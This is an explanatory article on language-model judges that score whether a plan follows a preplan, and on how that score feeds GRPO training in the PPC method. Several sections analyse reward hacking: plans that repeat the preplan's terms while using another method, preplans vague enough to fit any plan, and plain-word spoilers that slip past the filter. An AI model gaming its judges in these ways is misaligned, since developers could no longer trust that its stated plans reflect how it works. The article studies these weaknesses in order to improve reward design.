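# Language-model judges of plan adherence as a training reward

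## What a plan-adherence judge measures and how its score trains a model

A plan-adherence judge is a language model that scores how well a plan follows an earlier statement of strategy. Developers use such judges in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the basic design, the model answers a problem in three parts. It first writes a preplan, a short text on what kind of problem this is, which tools may help and what to watch for. It then writes the plan, a numbered list of the steps it says it will take, and finally the execution, which is the worked solution. Part of the reward depends on whether the judge finds that the plan follows the preplan.

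Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, use the equation 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 to introduce one such method, PPC (Preplan-Plan-CoT, where CoT stands for "chain of thought"). Suppose the task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy it. Every term has degree two, so a good preplan would include advice to factor the equation and a warning that each factor represents a whole line of solutions. A plan based on this advice leads to (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y) = 0. One line contains 51 pairs and the other 67. Both contain (0, 0), so the total is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

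Another plan could treat the equation as a quadratic in x and use the discriminant, which is 289y². This is a perfect square, so x = 3y/4 or x = −2y/3, and a careful solver again gets 117. Wang and Zhang consider this route more fragile. It is mathematically valid, but only the plan that factors follows the strategy.

### Quality, adherence and dependence

Plan quality is how good a plan is for the task, regardless of what the preplan recommended. Adherence is how closely the plan follows the stated strategy. The discriminant plan has good quality but poor adherence. A plan that factors the equation but counts the shared point (0, 0) twice has good adherence but poor quality, because it produces a wrong count.

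Dependence is the property that the plan would have been different had the preplan been different. It is easy to confuse with adherence, because a plan that depends on its preplan in the intended way will also match it. But a match can arise without dependence. Imagine two models. One does what its preplan recommends. The other factors every equation of this kind, no matter what it has just written. On the equation above, both models write a preplan that recommends factoring and then a plan that factors, and the texts could be identical word for word. A judge that reads one preplan and one plan receives exactly the same input in the two cases, so it has no basis for scoring them differently. A better judge would not help, since the missing information is not in the texts. (Dependence without adherence is possible too. A model that always did the opposite of what its preplan advised would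 depend on it completely.)

A match is some evidence that the preplan influenced the plan. If the preplan recommends a method that the model rarely picks by itself, and the plan uses it, the preplan probably influenced the choice. Factoring is an obvious method for this equation, so a match here is weak evidence.

The same model writes the preplan and the plan with the question in view, so the two would often agree even if the preplan had no influence. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about checklists and rubrics that a model fills in before it reaches a decision. The decision may match the checklist even though the model reached it directly from the input. The paper therefore separates self-consistency, where the decision matches the model's own checklist, from a stricter property, where the decision also matches the checklist after an experimenter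 has edited it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) similarly distinguishes "stance consistency", meaning that the parts of an output support the same answer or explain why they depart from it, from "causal influence", which exists only if different reasoning would have changed what comes next.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws an older version of this distinction, between plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) and faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output). An adherence score is closer to plausibility, with a language model in place of the human reader.

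Observing whether a plan depends on its preplan requires running the model again. In an intervention test, a researcher gives the model the same question with a different preplan and checks whether the plan changes. An ordinary adherence reward does not include this second run.

### Why anyone rewards adherence

The simplest reward for a mathematics problem is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This kind of reward does not depend on the steps that led to the answer, so a correct guess with an invented justification can score as high as a proper derivation (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*).

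The same gap affects preplans. The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete output it samples during training. Suppose two rollouts reach the right answer, but the policy used its preplan to write the plan in one and ignored it in the other. Both earn a reward of 1, so the training algorithm reinforces the whole text of each, including the ignored preplan. Wang and Zhang worry about this outcome because a policy that first learned from example solutions can reproduce the fluent, well-organized form of a preplan, and a reward for correct answers does not directly make the plan follow from it. They add an adherence reward, the part of the training reward that comes from a plan-adherence score, to encourage plans that follow from their preplans.

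If following a good preplan helps, rollouts that follow one will be right more often, so the reward for correct answers already favors them on average. But that signal is faint on problems that the policy solves or fails whether or not it follows the preplan, and an adherence reward supplies a signal there too. The risk is that the adherence reward also rewards following a preplan where doing so does not help, so a policy with a poor preplan gets more reward for sticking to it than for dropping it.

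Another reason to reward plan adherence has little to do with accuracy: people may want to read a stated strategy and act on it. Somov and colleagues give the example of a doctor who corrects an item on a model's diagnostic checklist and expects the final decision to change accordingly. This works only if the decision depends on the checklist, but the judge can only score whether the decision adheres to it. Much of the difficulty with this kind of reward comes from the difference between adherence and dependence.

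### How a language model becomes a judge

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the general technique as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. Developers can fine-tune a model for grading, but a general-purpose model with the right prompt also works as a judge.

In rough outline, scoring plan adherence starts with a program that inserts the question, the preplan and the plan into a fixed template. The template also contains instructions for the judge, such as to rate from 1 to 5 how closely the plan keeps to the strategy, ignore whether the plan is any good, and reply with one number. The judge then generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a second piece of code searches the reply for the score.

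A careless rule for extracting the score from the judge's reply may pick up the 5 in "I would give this a 4 out of 5". Gu and colleagues describe extraction rules of this type as brittle. Developers can ask for a strict format or restrict the tokens the judge can produce. They can also ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability the judge assigns to "Yes", which gives a continuous score between 0 and 1 instead of a few whole numbers. With any of these options, small changes in the prompt's wording and the randomness of text generation can still alter the score.

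The program then converts the score into a reward. For a 1–5 scale, it can use (score − 1)/4, which turns a 5 into 1, a 3 into 0.5 and a 1 into 0. A weight sets how much this reward counts relative to the reward for a correct answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, describe a conversion for true-or-false criteria in which the output receives a criterion's weight if the judge replies "True" and nothing otherwise.

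Many designs use a frozen judge, whose parameters do not change while the policy trains. Zhang and colleagues freeze theirs to keep the feedback stable, so the judge applies the same standard to the same text throughout training. But a frozen judge also keeps its blind spots, and the policy can run into them at any point in training.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A reward alone does not tell the algorithm whether a rollout was good for its problem. A reward of 1 is unremarkable on an easy question and valuable on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe as widely adopted, deals with this by comparison. The policy answers the same question several times, and the algorithm measures each rollout against the others in its group.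 For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread around their mean. A positive advantage means that the rollout did better than its group, and the algorithm makes its tokens more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely. GRPO limits how far a single update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

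In an example group of four rollouts on the equation above, all four preplans recommend factoring. A correct answer earns 1, and the adherence score, converted to a 0-to-1 scale, has an arbitrary weight of 0.2.

| Method in the plan | Final answer | Judge's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | Correct | 5 | 1.2 | +1.18 |
| Discriminant | Correct | 1 | 1.0 | +0.78 |
| Factoring | Wrong | 5 | 0.2 | −0.78 |
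| Discriminant | Wrong | 1 | 0.0 | −1.18 |

The mean reward is (1.2 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.0)/4 = 0.6. The distances from the mean are 0.6, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.6. Their squares average 0.26, and the square root of that, about 0.51, is the standard deviation. Dividing each distance by 0.51 gives the last column. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the result depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Some software divides the sum of squares by G − 1, here 3, and the advantages then shrink to about ±1.02 and ±0.68.)

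Without the adherence reward, the two correct rollouts would each have an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1. With it, the correct rollout that used the discriminant still gains probability, but less than the correct one that factored. Correctness still has more influence than adherence.

This changes when all the rollouts in a group are correct. Suppose that three of them factor and one uses the discriminant. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0, so the advantages are +0.58 for each rollout that factors and −1.73 for the one that does not. Halving the weight to 0.1 leaves the advantages the same, because the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink by half. On questions that the policy always gets right, the judge's score therefore determines the entire update, even when its weight is small.

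Dividing by the standard deviation causes this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that this step gives more weight to questions whose answers vary little in correctness, and describes a proposal to omit it. Omitting it makes hard questions, where only a few rollouts in a group succeed, count for less. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every distance from the mean is zero and the group provides no signal about which rollout to prefer. Implementations such as the one in *OR Else* set a small minimum for the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

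In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. The adherence score measures how well the plan fits the preplan, but the update applies to the preplan, the plan and the execution alike. A policy can therefore raise its score by writing plans that fit its preplans, as the designers hope, or by writing preplans that fit whatever plan it would have produced anyway.

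### Reward hacking and surface overlap

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Wang and colleagues trace it to the gap between the true objective, which training cannot compute, and the proxy used in its place. They link it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If some rollouts score well for the wrong reason, GRPO makes similar rollouts more common, so reward hacking can occur without any intention to cheat.

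Surface overlap means shared words or phrases between two texts, whatever their meaning. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which grade translations and summaries against reference texts, rely heavily on it, and Gu and colleagues present language-model judges as a way to capture what those metrics miss. But the judge still works from the text alone. A plan that begins "Following the factoring strategy, compute the discriminant" repeats the preplan's key term but uses none of its method. If the judge gives that plan a 4, the policy can earn most of the adherence reward while still using the discriminant.

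## The PPC preplan judge: its prompt, its reward and the reported gains

In PPC, the policy learns to refer to its preplan before any judge scores its plans. Wang and Zhang first fine-tune the policy on example solutions written by larger models, which were instructed to make the steps of a plan refer to the preplan's strategy. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that includes the adherence judge's score.

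### Writing the training examples

Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, writes each preplan from the question. Its prompt gives it the role of a teacher who briefs a student but must not solve the problem. It has to write a paragraph of about four to eight sentences covering the type of problem, the tools likely to help, the general direction, the constraints and the pitfalls. The preplan may name a theorem but not apply it, and it must not contain derivations, computed values, step-by-step procedures or any formula longer than 15 characters.

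The same model then receives the question and the preplan and writes a plan of four to seven steps. Each step has a title and a sentence that explains what to do and why, and refers to the preplan's strategy. The prompt forbids a different approach. For the equation 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, a step might read: "Factor the left side, because the analysis suggests that each factor gives a line of solutions." This is a sensible way to get plans that build on their preplans, but the policy also learns to phrase its steps with references to the preplan, and it can keep doing so even when the preplan has no influence on the method it chooses.

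DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for long reasoning, then solves the problem from the question and the plan, without seeing the preplan. Qwen3-235B reorganizes the result so that its step titles match those of the plan. (The trained policy works differently. It writes all three parts as one continuous text, so its execution can draw on the preplan directly.)

Wang and Zhang keep an example only if its final answer is correct and its preplan passes two filters, one for length and one for revealing too much of the solution. They fine-tune each policy on the remaining examples for three epochs, then run GRPO for 500 steps with eight rollouts per question.

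### The four-part reward

With the published weights, the reward for a rollout is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{adherence}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}} - 0.1\,R_{\text{style}}$$

The outcome term depends mainly on the final answer. If the answer is wrong, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how close the solution path came to a correct one, and the rollout receives between 0 and 0.5. This judge must ignore how close the final number is, since a wrong method can produce a value near the right one. The partial credit gives GRPO a training signal on questions where most rollouts fail. Language-model judges therefore contribute to two of the four terms.

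The format term is a rule-based check. A rollout earns 0.3 if the preplan, plan and execution each appear exactly once and in order, with a marked final answer inside the execution and no text after it. The style term penalizes preplans that give away the solution. The adherence term adds at most 0.1.

If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct and well-formed rollout scores 1.3 before the style and adherence terms. A wrong answer can score at most 0.9 in total, so among well-formed rollouts the adherence term never makes a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

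No term in the reward compares the execution with the plan, and the adherence judge is not given the execution. A policy could therefore write a plan that follows its preplan closely, solve the problem in some other way, and keep the full adherence reward. The example solutions discourage this, because the step titles in their executions match those in their plans.

### The judge's five levels

Wang and Zhang use a frozen, instruction-tuned language model as the adherence judge but do not say which one. The judge receives the question, the preplan and the plan. Its scale is paraphrased below.

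| Score | Description of the plan | Can one preplan and one plan show this? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | It carries out the preplan's strategy closely. Tools named in the preplan appear in its steps. A preplan with another approach would have led to a different plan. | The first two parts, yes. The third, no. |
| 4 | It mostly follows the preplan, with a little unrelated material or one missing element. | Yes |
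| 3 | It reflects part of the strategy but also goes in directions that the preplan did not suggest. | Yes |
| 2 | It has only a loose connection to the preplan. A different preplan would have led to much the same plan. | The loose connection, yes. The rest, no. |
| 1 | It ignores or contradicts the preplan. | Yes |

The prompt also instructs the judge to score how well the plan's strategy matches the preplan's, regardless of the plan's quality. A mediocre plan that follows its preplan should get a high score. If the preplan for the equation above recommended factoring, the discriminant plan deserves a 1 or a 2, even if it is correct.

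Level 5 is less clear because it combines a visible cue with a counterfactual. The judge can check whether the preplan's tools appear in the plan, but not what the policy would have written after a different preplan. Under the scale's wording, a model that factors every equation regardless of its preplan should score 2 and a model that follows its preplan should score 5, even if they write identical text. The judge therefore has to guess at the counterfactual, and the named tools are the easiest evidence to find.

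The judge outputs a single integer with no explanation, so the score takes little compute to produce and is easy for a program to read. But a developer reading the logs cannot tell whether the judge gave a 5 for a shared method or a repeated term.

Wang and Zhang report no comparison between this judge and human ratings. They do check another judge in the same paper, which sorts wrong solutions into failures to understand the problem and failures to carry out a sound approach. They ran that analysis with DeepSeek-V4 and again with a Qwen model, and both found the fewest failures of understanding under PPC. Agreement between two language models is a fairly weak check, because they can share the same mistakes. (The comparison also uses counts of failures, and PPC has fewer wrong answers to sort in the first place.)

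### Preplans that say too much or too little

A preplan that already contains the derivation is trivially easy to follow. If it factors the equation and counts the points on each line, the plan only has to repeat it, and the judge would be right to give a 5. The policy would then earn the adherence reward without separating the analysis of the problem from its solution, which is the purpose of a preplan. Wang and Zhang guard against this with a rule-based "spoiler score". A program gives the preplan one point for each of six signals:

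- wording that reports a completed derivation, such as "simplifies to" or "yields"
- three or more equality or congruence signs
- two or more formulas of at least 30 characters
- a whole number with three or more digits
- wording that announces a result, such as "we get"
- four or more formulas of any length

Wang and Zhang discard training examples whose preplans score above 2. During reinforcement learning, they subtract 0.1 from a rollout's reward for each point above 2. The penalty for a preplan score of 3 therefore equals the reward for a perfect adherence score.

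Two preplans that both led to correct answers illustrate the filter. The first, for a contour integral, states which singular points lie inside the contour and describes how to multiply two series and extract a coefficient. It scores 4, so the filter discards it. The second, for a problem about remainders modulo 1001, names the Chinese remainder theorem, notes that 1001 is the product of 7, 11 and 13, and warns against mixing up the moduli. It scores 2, so the filter keeps it, though the number 1001 alone accounts for one of its points.

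The signals depend on the form of the text, so they can also miss a real spoiler. Consider this preplan for the equation above: "The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so the solutions lie on two lines with 51 and 67 points, one of them shared, 117 in all." Applying the published rules by hand gives a score of 1, for the three-digit number. The list of derivation phrases includes "reduces to" and "becomes" but not "factors into". The preplan contains the decisive step and the final answer but incurs no penalty. Wang and Zhang chose an additive score to catch accumulated computation, since even a purely analytical preplan may use a little notation. This scoring also lets a short spoiler in plain words go unpenalized.

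A policy could also go to the opposite extreme and write a preplan so vague that any plan fits it, such as "Identify the structure of the equation, choose suitable tools and watch for special cases." Factoring and using the discriminant both fit this advice. Its spoiler score is 0, and because it names no tools, the plan cannot leave any of them out.

The prompt for the example preplans calls for specific content, and the length filter removes those under 150 tokens, so the policy starts from fairly detailed preplans. Once reinforcement learning begins, though, no term in the reward directly penalizes vagueness. A strict judge might give a plan written from a vague preplan a 2 because it would look the same under another preplan, while a lenient one might give it a 5 because nothing in it conflicts with the advice. The outcome term discourages vague preplans only if they reduce accuracy,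 and the reduction may be small. When Wang and Zhang replaced the preplans of the trained Qwen3-4B policy with a content-free placeholder, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell only from 97.2% to 94.2%.

### How a weight of 0.1 can produce a large advantage

The adherence reward is at most 0.1, compared with 1 for a correct answer, but whether its effect on training is small depends on the other rollouts in the group. The following calculation uses the standard GRPO formula and PPC's group size of eight, not measurements from PPC's training runs.

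Suppose that all eight rollouts are correct, well formed and free of style penalties. The judge gives seven plans a 4 and one plan a 5. Let δ be the reward for one extra level on the judge's scale. (It is 0.025 if a score of 1 earns nothing and a score of 5 earns 0.1.) The group's mean lies δ/8 above the reward of the seven, so the eighth rollout is 7δ/8 above the mean and the others are δ/8 below it. The standard deviation is

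$$\sqrt{\frac{(7\delta/8)^2 + 7(\delta/8)^2}{8}} = \frac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,\delta \approx 0.33\,\delta$$

and the advantage of the eighth rollout is

$$A = \frac{7\delta/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The size of δ cancels, so the weight doesn't affect the advantage, as in the earlier group of four correct rollouts. The advantage is about 2.47 if the software divides the sum of squares by seven instead of eight.

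This advantage of 2.65 is the largest that a rollout in a group of eight can have. The only correct rollout in a group also gets 2.65 if the seven failures all earn the same reward. So one extra level of adherence on a question the policy already solves can produce as large an advantage as solving a question it nearly always fails.

The same extra level has little effect when the group contains both right and wrong answers. In the table's second row, four rollouts are correct and four get no reward for their answers, and one of the correct rollouts has the higher adherence score.

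| Group of eight | Advantage with the higher adherence score | Advantage of the other correct rollouts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
| Four correct, four wrong | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The difference is about sixty times smaller in the mixed group. It rises to about 0.10 if the wrong solutions all receive the maximum partial credit of 0.5, because the rewards for right and wrong solutions are then closer.

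As a policy improves, groups in which every answer is correct become more common. A policy that solves a question 90% of the time will get all eight rollouts right in about 43% of groups (0.9⁸), compared with 0.4% for a policy that solves it 50% of the time. The adherence term therefore gains influence during training, even though its weight is fixed, unless developers keep adding harder questions.

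Two other research groups derived the same cancellation for rewards that do not involve plans. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) added a reward based on a model's confidence or uncertainty over the course of a solution. They gave it a weight of 0.1 and also used groups of eight answers. They found that the weight approximately cancels when all the answers in a group agree, but generally not when they differ. They caution that the advantage alone does not determine how far the model's parameters move, because the change also depends on the gradients, limits on update size and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

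*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI Team, describes the same problem with a penalty for long or costly solutions, and its experiments suggest that the problem matters in practice. The team trained a 27-billion-parameter model across four environments. When the small penalty dominated groups in which every attempt succeeded, the model wrote shorter outputs, but its accuracy leveled off well below the level reached with ordinary reinforcement learning. With a correction, accuracy was comparable to ordinary training and outputs were still 32.5% shorter.

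Normalization magnifies a judge's errors in the same way. If all eight plans follow their preplans equally well but the judge gives one of them a 5 because of a turn of phrase, that rollout still receives an advantage of 2.65. If the judge gives all eight the same score, the adherence term has no effect. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that language-model judges can score the same response differently when only its presentation changes, and that such an error can turn a positive advantage negative if it is comparable in size to the true difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a question. Random errors slow learning but tend to average out over many groups, whereas a consistent preference for repeated terms would persist, and the policy could learn to exploit it.

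One possible remedy is the correction in *Qwen-Planner-Agent*, which sets a minimum standard deviation for groups with a high success rate. If the method treats a success rate of 90% as high, the minimum is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. In the PPC example, with δ = 0.025, this would reduce the advantage from 2.65 to about 0.07, and the weight of 0.1 would again make the adherence term small.

Another option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this helped with noisy, closely spaced scores from a learned reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general responses, the win rate after adjusting for length rose from 48.74% to 52.57%. The change made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. But *GDPO* (2026) reports that in training for tool use, with separate rewards for correctness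 and format, removing the division lowered the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.33% to 0%. PPC also has a separate format reward, so it might face the same risk.

*GDPO* instead normalizes each part of the reward separately before adding them, which brought correct formatting to 80.66%. The MAI Team objects that this changes the parts' effective weights and can alter which rollouts rank highest. A floor keeps the ranking of the combined reward and limits only the scale of the advantages, so it is the better fit for a term the designers want to keep small.

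### The main results

Wang and Zhang trained four base models with PPC: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested each on five mathematics benchmarks, from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems from 2025. Each model produced 16 solutions per problem. Majority-vote accuracy counts a problem as solved if the most common answer is right, and pass@16 counts it as solved if at least one answer is right.

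PPC has the best result on 39 of the 40 figures, including at least two ties for first place, both on AIME25. The exception is majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B. Wang and Zhang report gains over the strongest baseline of 2.23 points in majority-vote accuracy and 3.06 points in pass@16. The extra preplan did not make solutions longer than those of plain GRPO. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, PPC's outputs averaged about 1,470 tokens, compared with 3,020 for GRPO.

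One of the baselines, PTA-GRPO, rewards plan quality instead of adherence. In *Plan Then Action* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes several plans for a question and then solves the question several times from each plan. A plan gets a higher reward if a larger share of its solutions are correct, relative to the other plans. This needs no language-model judge, but it does not measure whether the solutions follow the plan, so a plan that the policy ignores can still score well on an easy question. In the paper's own ablation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the plan reward lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 58.46% to 54.56%.

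In Wang and Zhang's rerun with Qwen2.5-7B, PTA-GRPO reached 16.67% on AIME25 and PPC reached 20.00%. Dou and colleagues report higher scores for PTA-GRPO on the same benchmark: 29.25% after training on 60,000 problems and 21.03% with 4,000. Their results suggest that PTA-GRPO performed worse in the rerun than in its designers' own tests, and PPC's lead over it may depend on the training setup Wang and Zhang chose. The higher scores do not show that PTA-GRPO is the better method, because Dou and colleagues used a different training setup and report averages over 64 runs, not majority votes.

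Wang and Zhang argue that PPC's consistent advantage over the baselines isolates the effect of the preplan, but PPC differs from them in other ways too. Their plain GRPO baseline uses a right-or-wrong reward, while PPC gives partial credit for near misses and adds a style penalty and an adherence judge. Only the ablation, which changes the reward terms within PPC, provides evidence of how much the judge contributes.

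### What the ablation shows about the adherence term

The ablation starts with the outcome reward and adds the other terms, keeping the format reward throughout. The largest changes are on AIME25 with Qwen3-4B.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Majority-vote accuracy on AIME25 | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.00% | 18 |
| Outcome reward | 46.67% | 14 |
| Style penalty added | 53.33% | 16 |
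| Adherence reward added | 60.00% | 18 |
| Full PPC | 63.33% | 19 |

Wang and Zhang emphasize the gain of 16.67 points from the outcome reward to full PPC. Most of that gain makes up for a loss, because the model trained with the outcome reward solves four fewer problems than the untrained model. The model trained with full PPC solves one more problem than the untrained model.

The score rises by 6.67 points, or two problems, when the adherence reward is added. If exactly two results changed, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, both would get better one time in four.

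Repeated experiments in other papers show how much scores on such small benchmarks can vary. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with each of two methods, and the standard deviations on AIME25 were 1.92 and 3.33 points. *TGRL* (2026) repeated only the evaluation, with five random seeds, and found standard deviations of typically 1 to 4 points on AIME25 and two similar competition sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found large variation on a larger benchmark, MATH-500, even after averaging five evaluation runs. It also found that different computing clusters gave different scores with the same model and seeds. These studies mostly measure the average accuracy of single answers, and a majority vote over 16 may be steadier. But Wang and Zhang give one figure per setting, with no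 measure of spread, and a second training run could easily produce a difference of two problems.

The pattern across models is better evidence than any single number. Adding the adherence reward raised 39 of the 40 figures and left the other unchanged. Excluding AIME25, majority-vote accuracy rose by an average of about 0.64 points across the four models and four larger benchmarks. The 40 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only four pairs of trained models. If the reward made no difference and each pair were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, all four would show a gain one time in sixteen. A small benefit is therefore plausible but not established.

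The last row of the ablation, full PPC, is harder to interpret. Wang and Zhang describe the rows as cumulative, so the row that adds adherence should already contain all four terms of the reward. Yet full PPC scores about 0.76 points higher than that row on average across the same four benchmarks, a larger gain than adding adherence produced.

It is unclear what changed between these two rows. The adherence row may in fact leave out the style penalty, so that only full PPC combines the two. If so, the fairest estimate of what adherence adds is the difference between full PPC and the row with the style penalty, about 1.4 points on these benchmarks. Or the last two rows may be separate runs of the same configuration. The difference between them would then reflect ordinary variation between runs, which would be as large as the apparent effect of the adherence reward.

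Higher accuracy would also not show why the adherence reward helped. When every rollout in a group is correct, the adherence reward provides a training signal and the outcome reward does not, so perhaps almost any preference among correct solutions would have some effect. Gwak and Ritter tested this possibility for their own reward by substituting random scores. They also describe a closer control, which computes the real scores and then, within each group, shuffles them among the rollouts that gave the majority answer. The shuffled scores have the same spread and produce advantages of the same size, but they don't indicate which solution earned them. Wang and Zhang's ablation has no such control. If PPC did as well with shuffled adherence scores, its gains could not come from the judge's ability to recognize a plan that follows its preplan.

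## Replacing the preplan to see whether the plan changes

The ablation measured accuracy, which can rise even if the policy never uses its preplan. Wang and Zhang also tested the finished PPC models on the 500 problems of MATH-500 by replacing the preplan partway through an output. They let the model write the plan and execution from there, then checked the final answer. The replacement preplan was shuffled (the model's own sentences in a different order), generic (a placeholder with no content), or mismatched (taken from another problem).

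The table gives majority-vote accuracy over 16 attempts. The last row shows the same models before any PPC training, when they answered without a preplan.

| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2% | 84.8% | 88.6% | 65.8% |
| Shuffled | 96.4% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 57.8% |
| Generic | 94.2% | 80.2% | 86.4% | 59.4% |
| Mismatched | 46.8% | 27.8% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
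| Untrained model, no preplan | 96.0% | 80.6% | 87.0% | 55.2% |

The models lost between 28.8 and 57.0 points when they received a mismatched preplan. A policy that ignored its preplan would have lost nothing, so their output clearly depends on the preplan in some way. Wang and Zhang go further and conclude that the adherence reward produced this reliance, and that the models rely on the content of the preplan and not on the order of its sentences. Both conclusions have weaker support than the claim that the models depend on the preplan at all.

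### What the replacements show

Wang and Zhang scored only the final answers, and a wrong answer does not show what the plan looked like. If a preplan about a contour integral precedes a question about integer solutions, the policy might follow the bad advice, start solving the other problem, or write an incoherent mixture. The policy could also often recover from a mismatched preplan, since at least one of Qwen3-4B's 16 attempts was right on 79.2% of the problems.

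A milder replacement would be more informative. For example, the replacement preplan for 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 could recommend using the discriminant instead of factoring. A policy that depends on its preplan would switch methods but could still reach the correct count of 117, so accuracy might not change, and a researcher would have to read the plan to notice the switch.

The generic preplan lowered scores by only 2.2 to 6.4 points, so on most problems the policy did not need the information in its preplan. When a model can already solve a problem, a good preplan adds little, but one written for a different problem can still do a lot of harm. In PPC's favor, these drops are large compared with its total gain on this benchmark, and all three Qwen models scored slightly below their untrained versions when given the generic preplan. But the policy had learned from detailed preplans, so part of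 the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

The evidence about sentence order is mixed. On the Qwen models, shuffling the preplan lowered scores by 0.8 to 2.2 points, less than the placeholder did, which fits the claim that content matters more than order. On Llama3.1-8B, the shuffled preplan did worse than the placeholder, even though it contains all the original information. That difference is 1.6 points, or eight problems, and could easily be chance. The 8.0-point drop from shuffling is harder to dismiss, and it is larger than the drop from the placeholder on any of the four models.

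### Did the adherence reward cause the dependence?

Answering this requires the same test on a model trained without the adherence reward. Wang and Zhang trained such models for their ablation but report no intervention test on them. The policies may instead have learned to depend on their preplans before reinforcement learning began, from fine-tuning examples whose plans already followed their preplans.

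Large drops also occur in models that never received an adherence reward. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful text, such as reasoning about a different question, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five benchmarks, including MATH-500. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Rambling with no content did less damage, much as the placeholder did in PPC.

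The larger models could identify the irrelevant text almost perfectly when asked, but they often continued it anyway. Yang and colleagues inspected 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures in which they had inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage. In 28 of them, the model carried on in the style of that passage. Their setup differs from PPC's because they inserted worked reasoning rather than a short analysis. Even so, language models' tendency to continue from whatever text comes before could explain much of the collapse in PPC.

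### Edits with one correct consequence

Somov and colleagues chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the decision, so each edit to that text implies exactly one correct decision. In one example, a model grades a chemistry answer with a rubric of eight true-or-false items, marks seven of them true, and gives a grade of 7. The researchers change one "True" to "False", leave the question and the student's answer unchanged, and ask for the grade again. If the model uses the rubric, it should now give a 6, and in this case it does.

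Let m be the structure that the model wrote, y its decision, and C(m) the decision that the rule assigns to that structure. An asterisk marks the structure and the decision after an edit. The two main measures are

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(m_i) = y_i\right]$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(m_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(m_i^{*}) = y_i^{*}\right]$$

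where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. F_ID measures self-consistency, which a judge can estimate from a single output. F_Strong also requires the right decision after the edit, so it takes a second run.

The experiment covered twelve models from four families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table gives averages over all twelve.

| Task | What the researchers edited | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap in points |
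|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, grading chemistry answers | Rubric items | 63% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC, checking claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| TabFact, checking statements against a table | A query on the table | 29% | 22% | 7 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | A variable's value in a step-by-step trace | 46% | 23% | 24 |

On TabFact, the models' decisions rarely matched their own queries to begin with, so the small gap there is not a sign of strong dependence. The largest model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen, had the largest gap. On CRUXEval, it matched its own trace in 74% of cases but passed both checks in only 16%. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models compute the answer directly from the code. A strong mathematics model could likewise choose its method directly from the question, whatever its preplan recommends.

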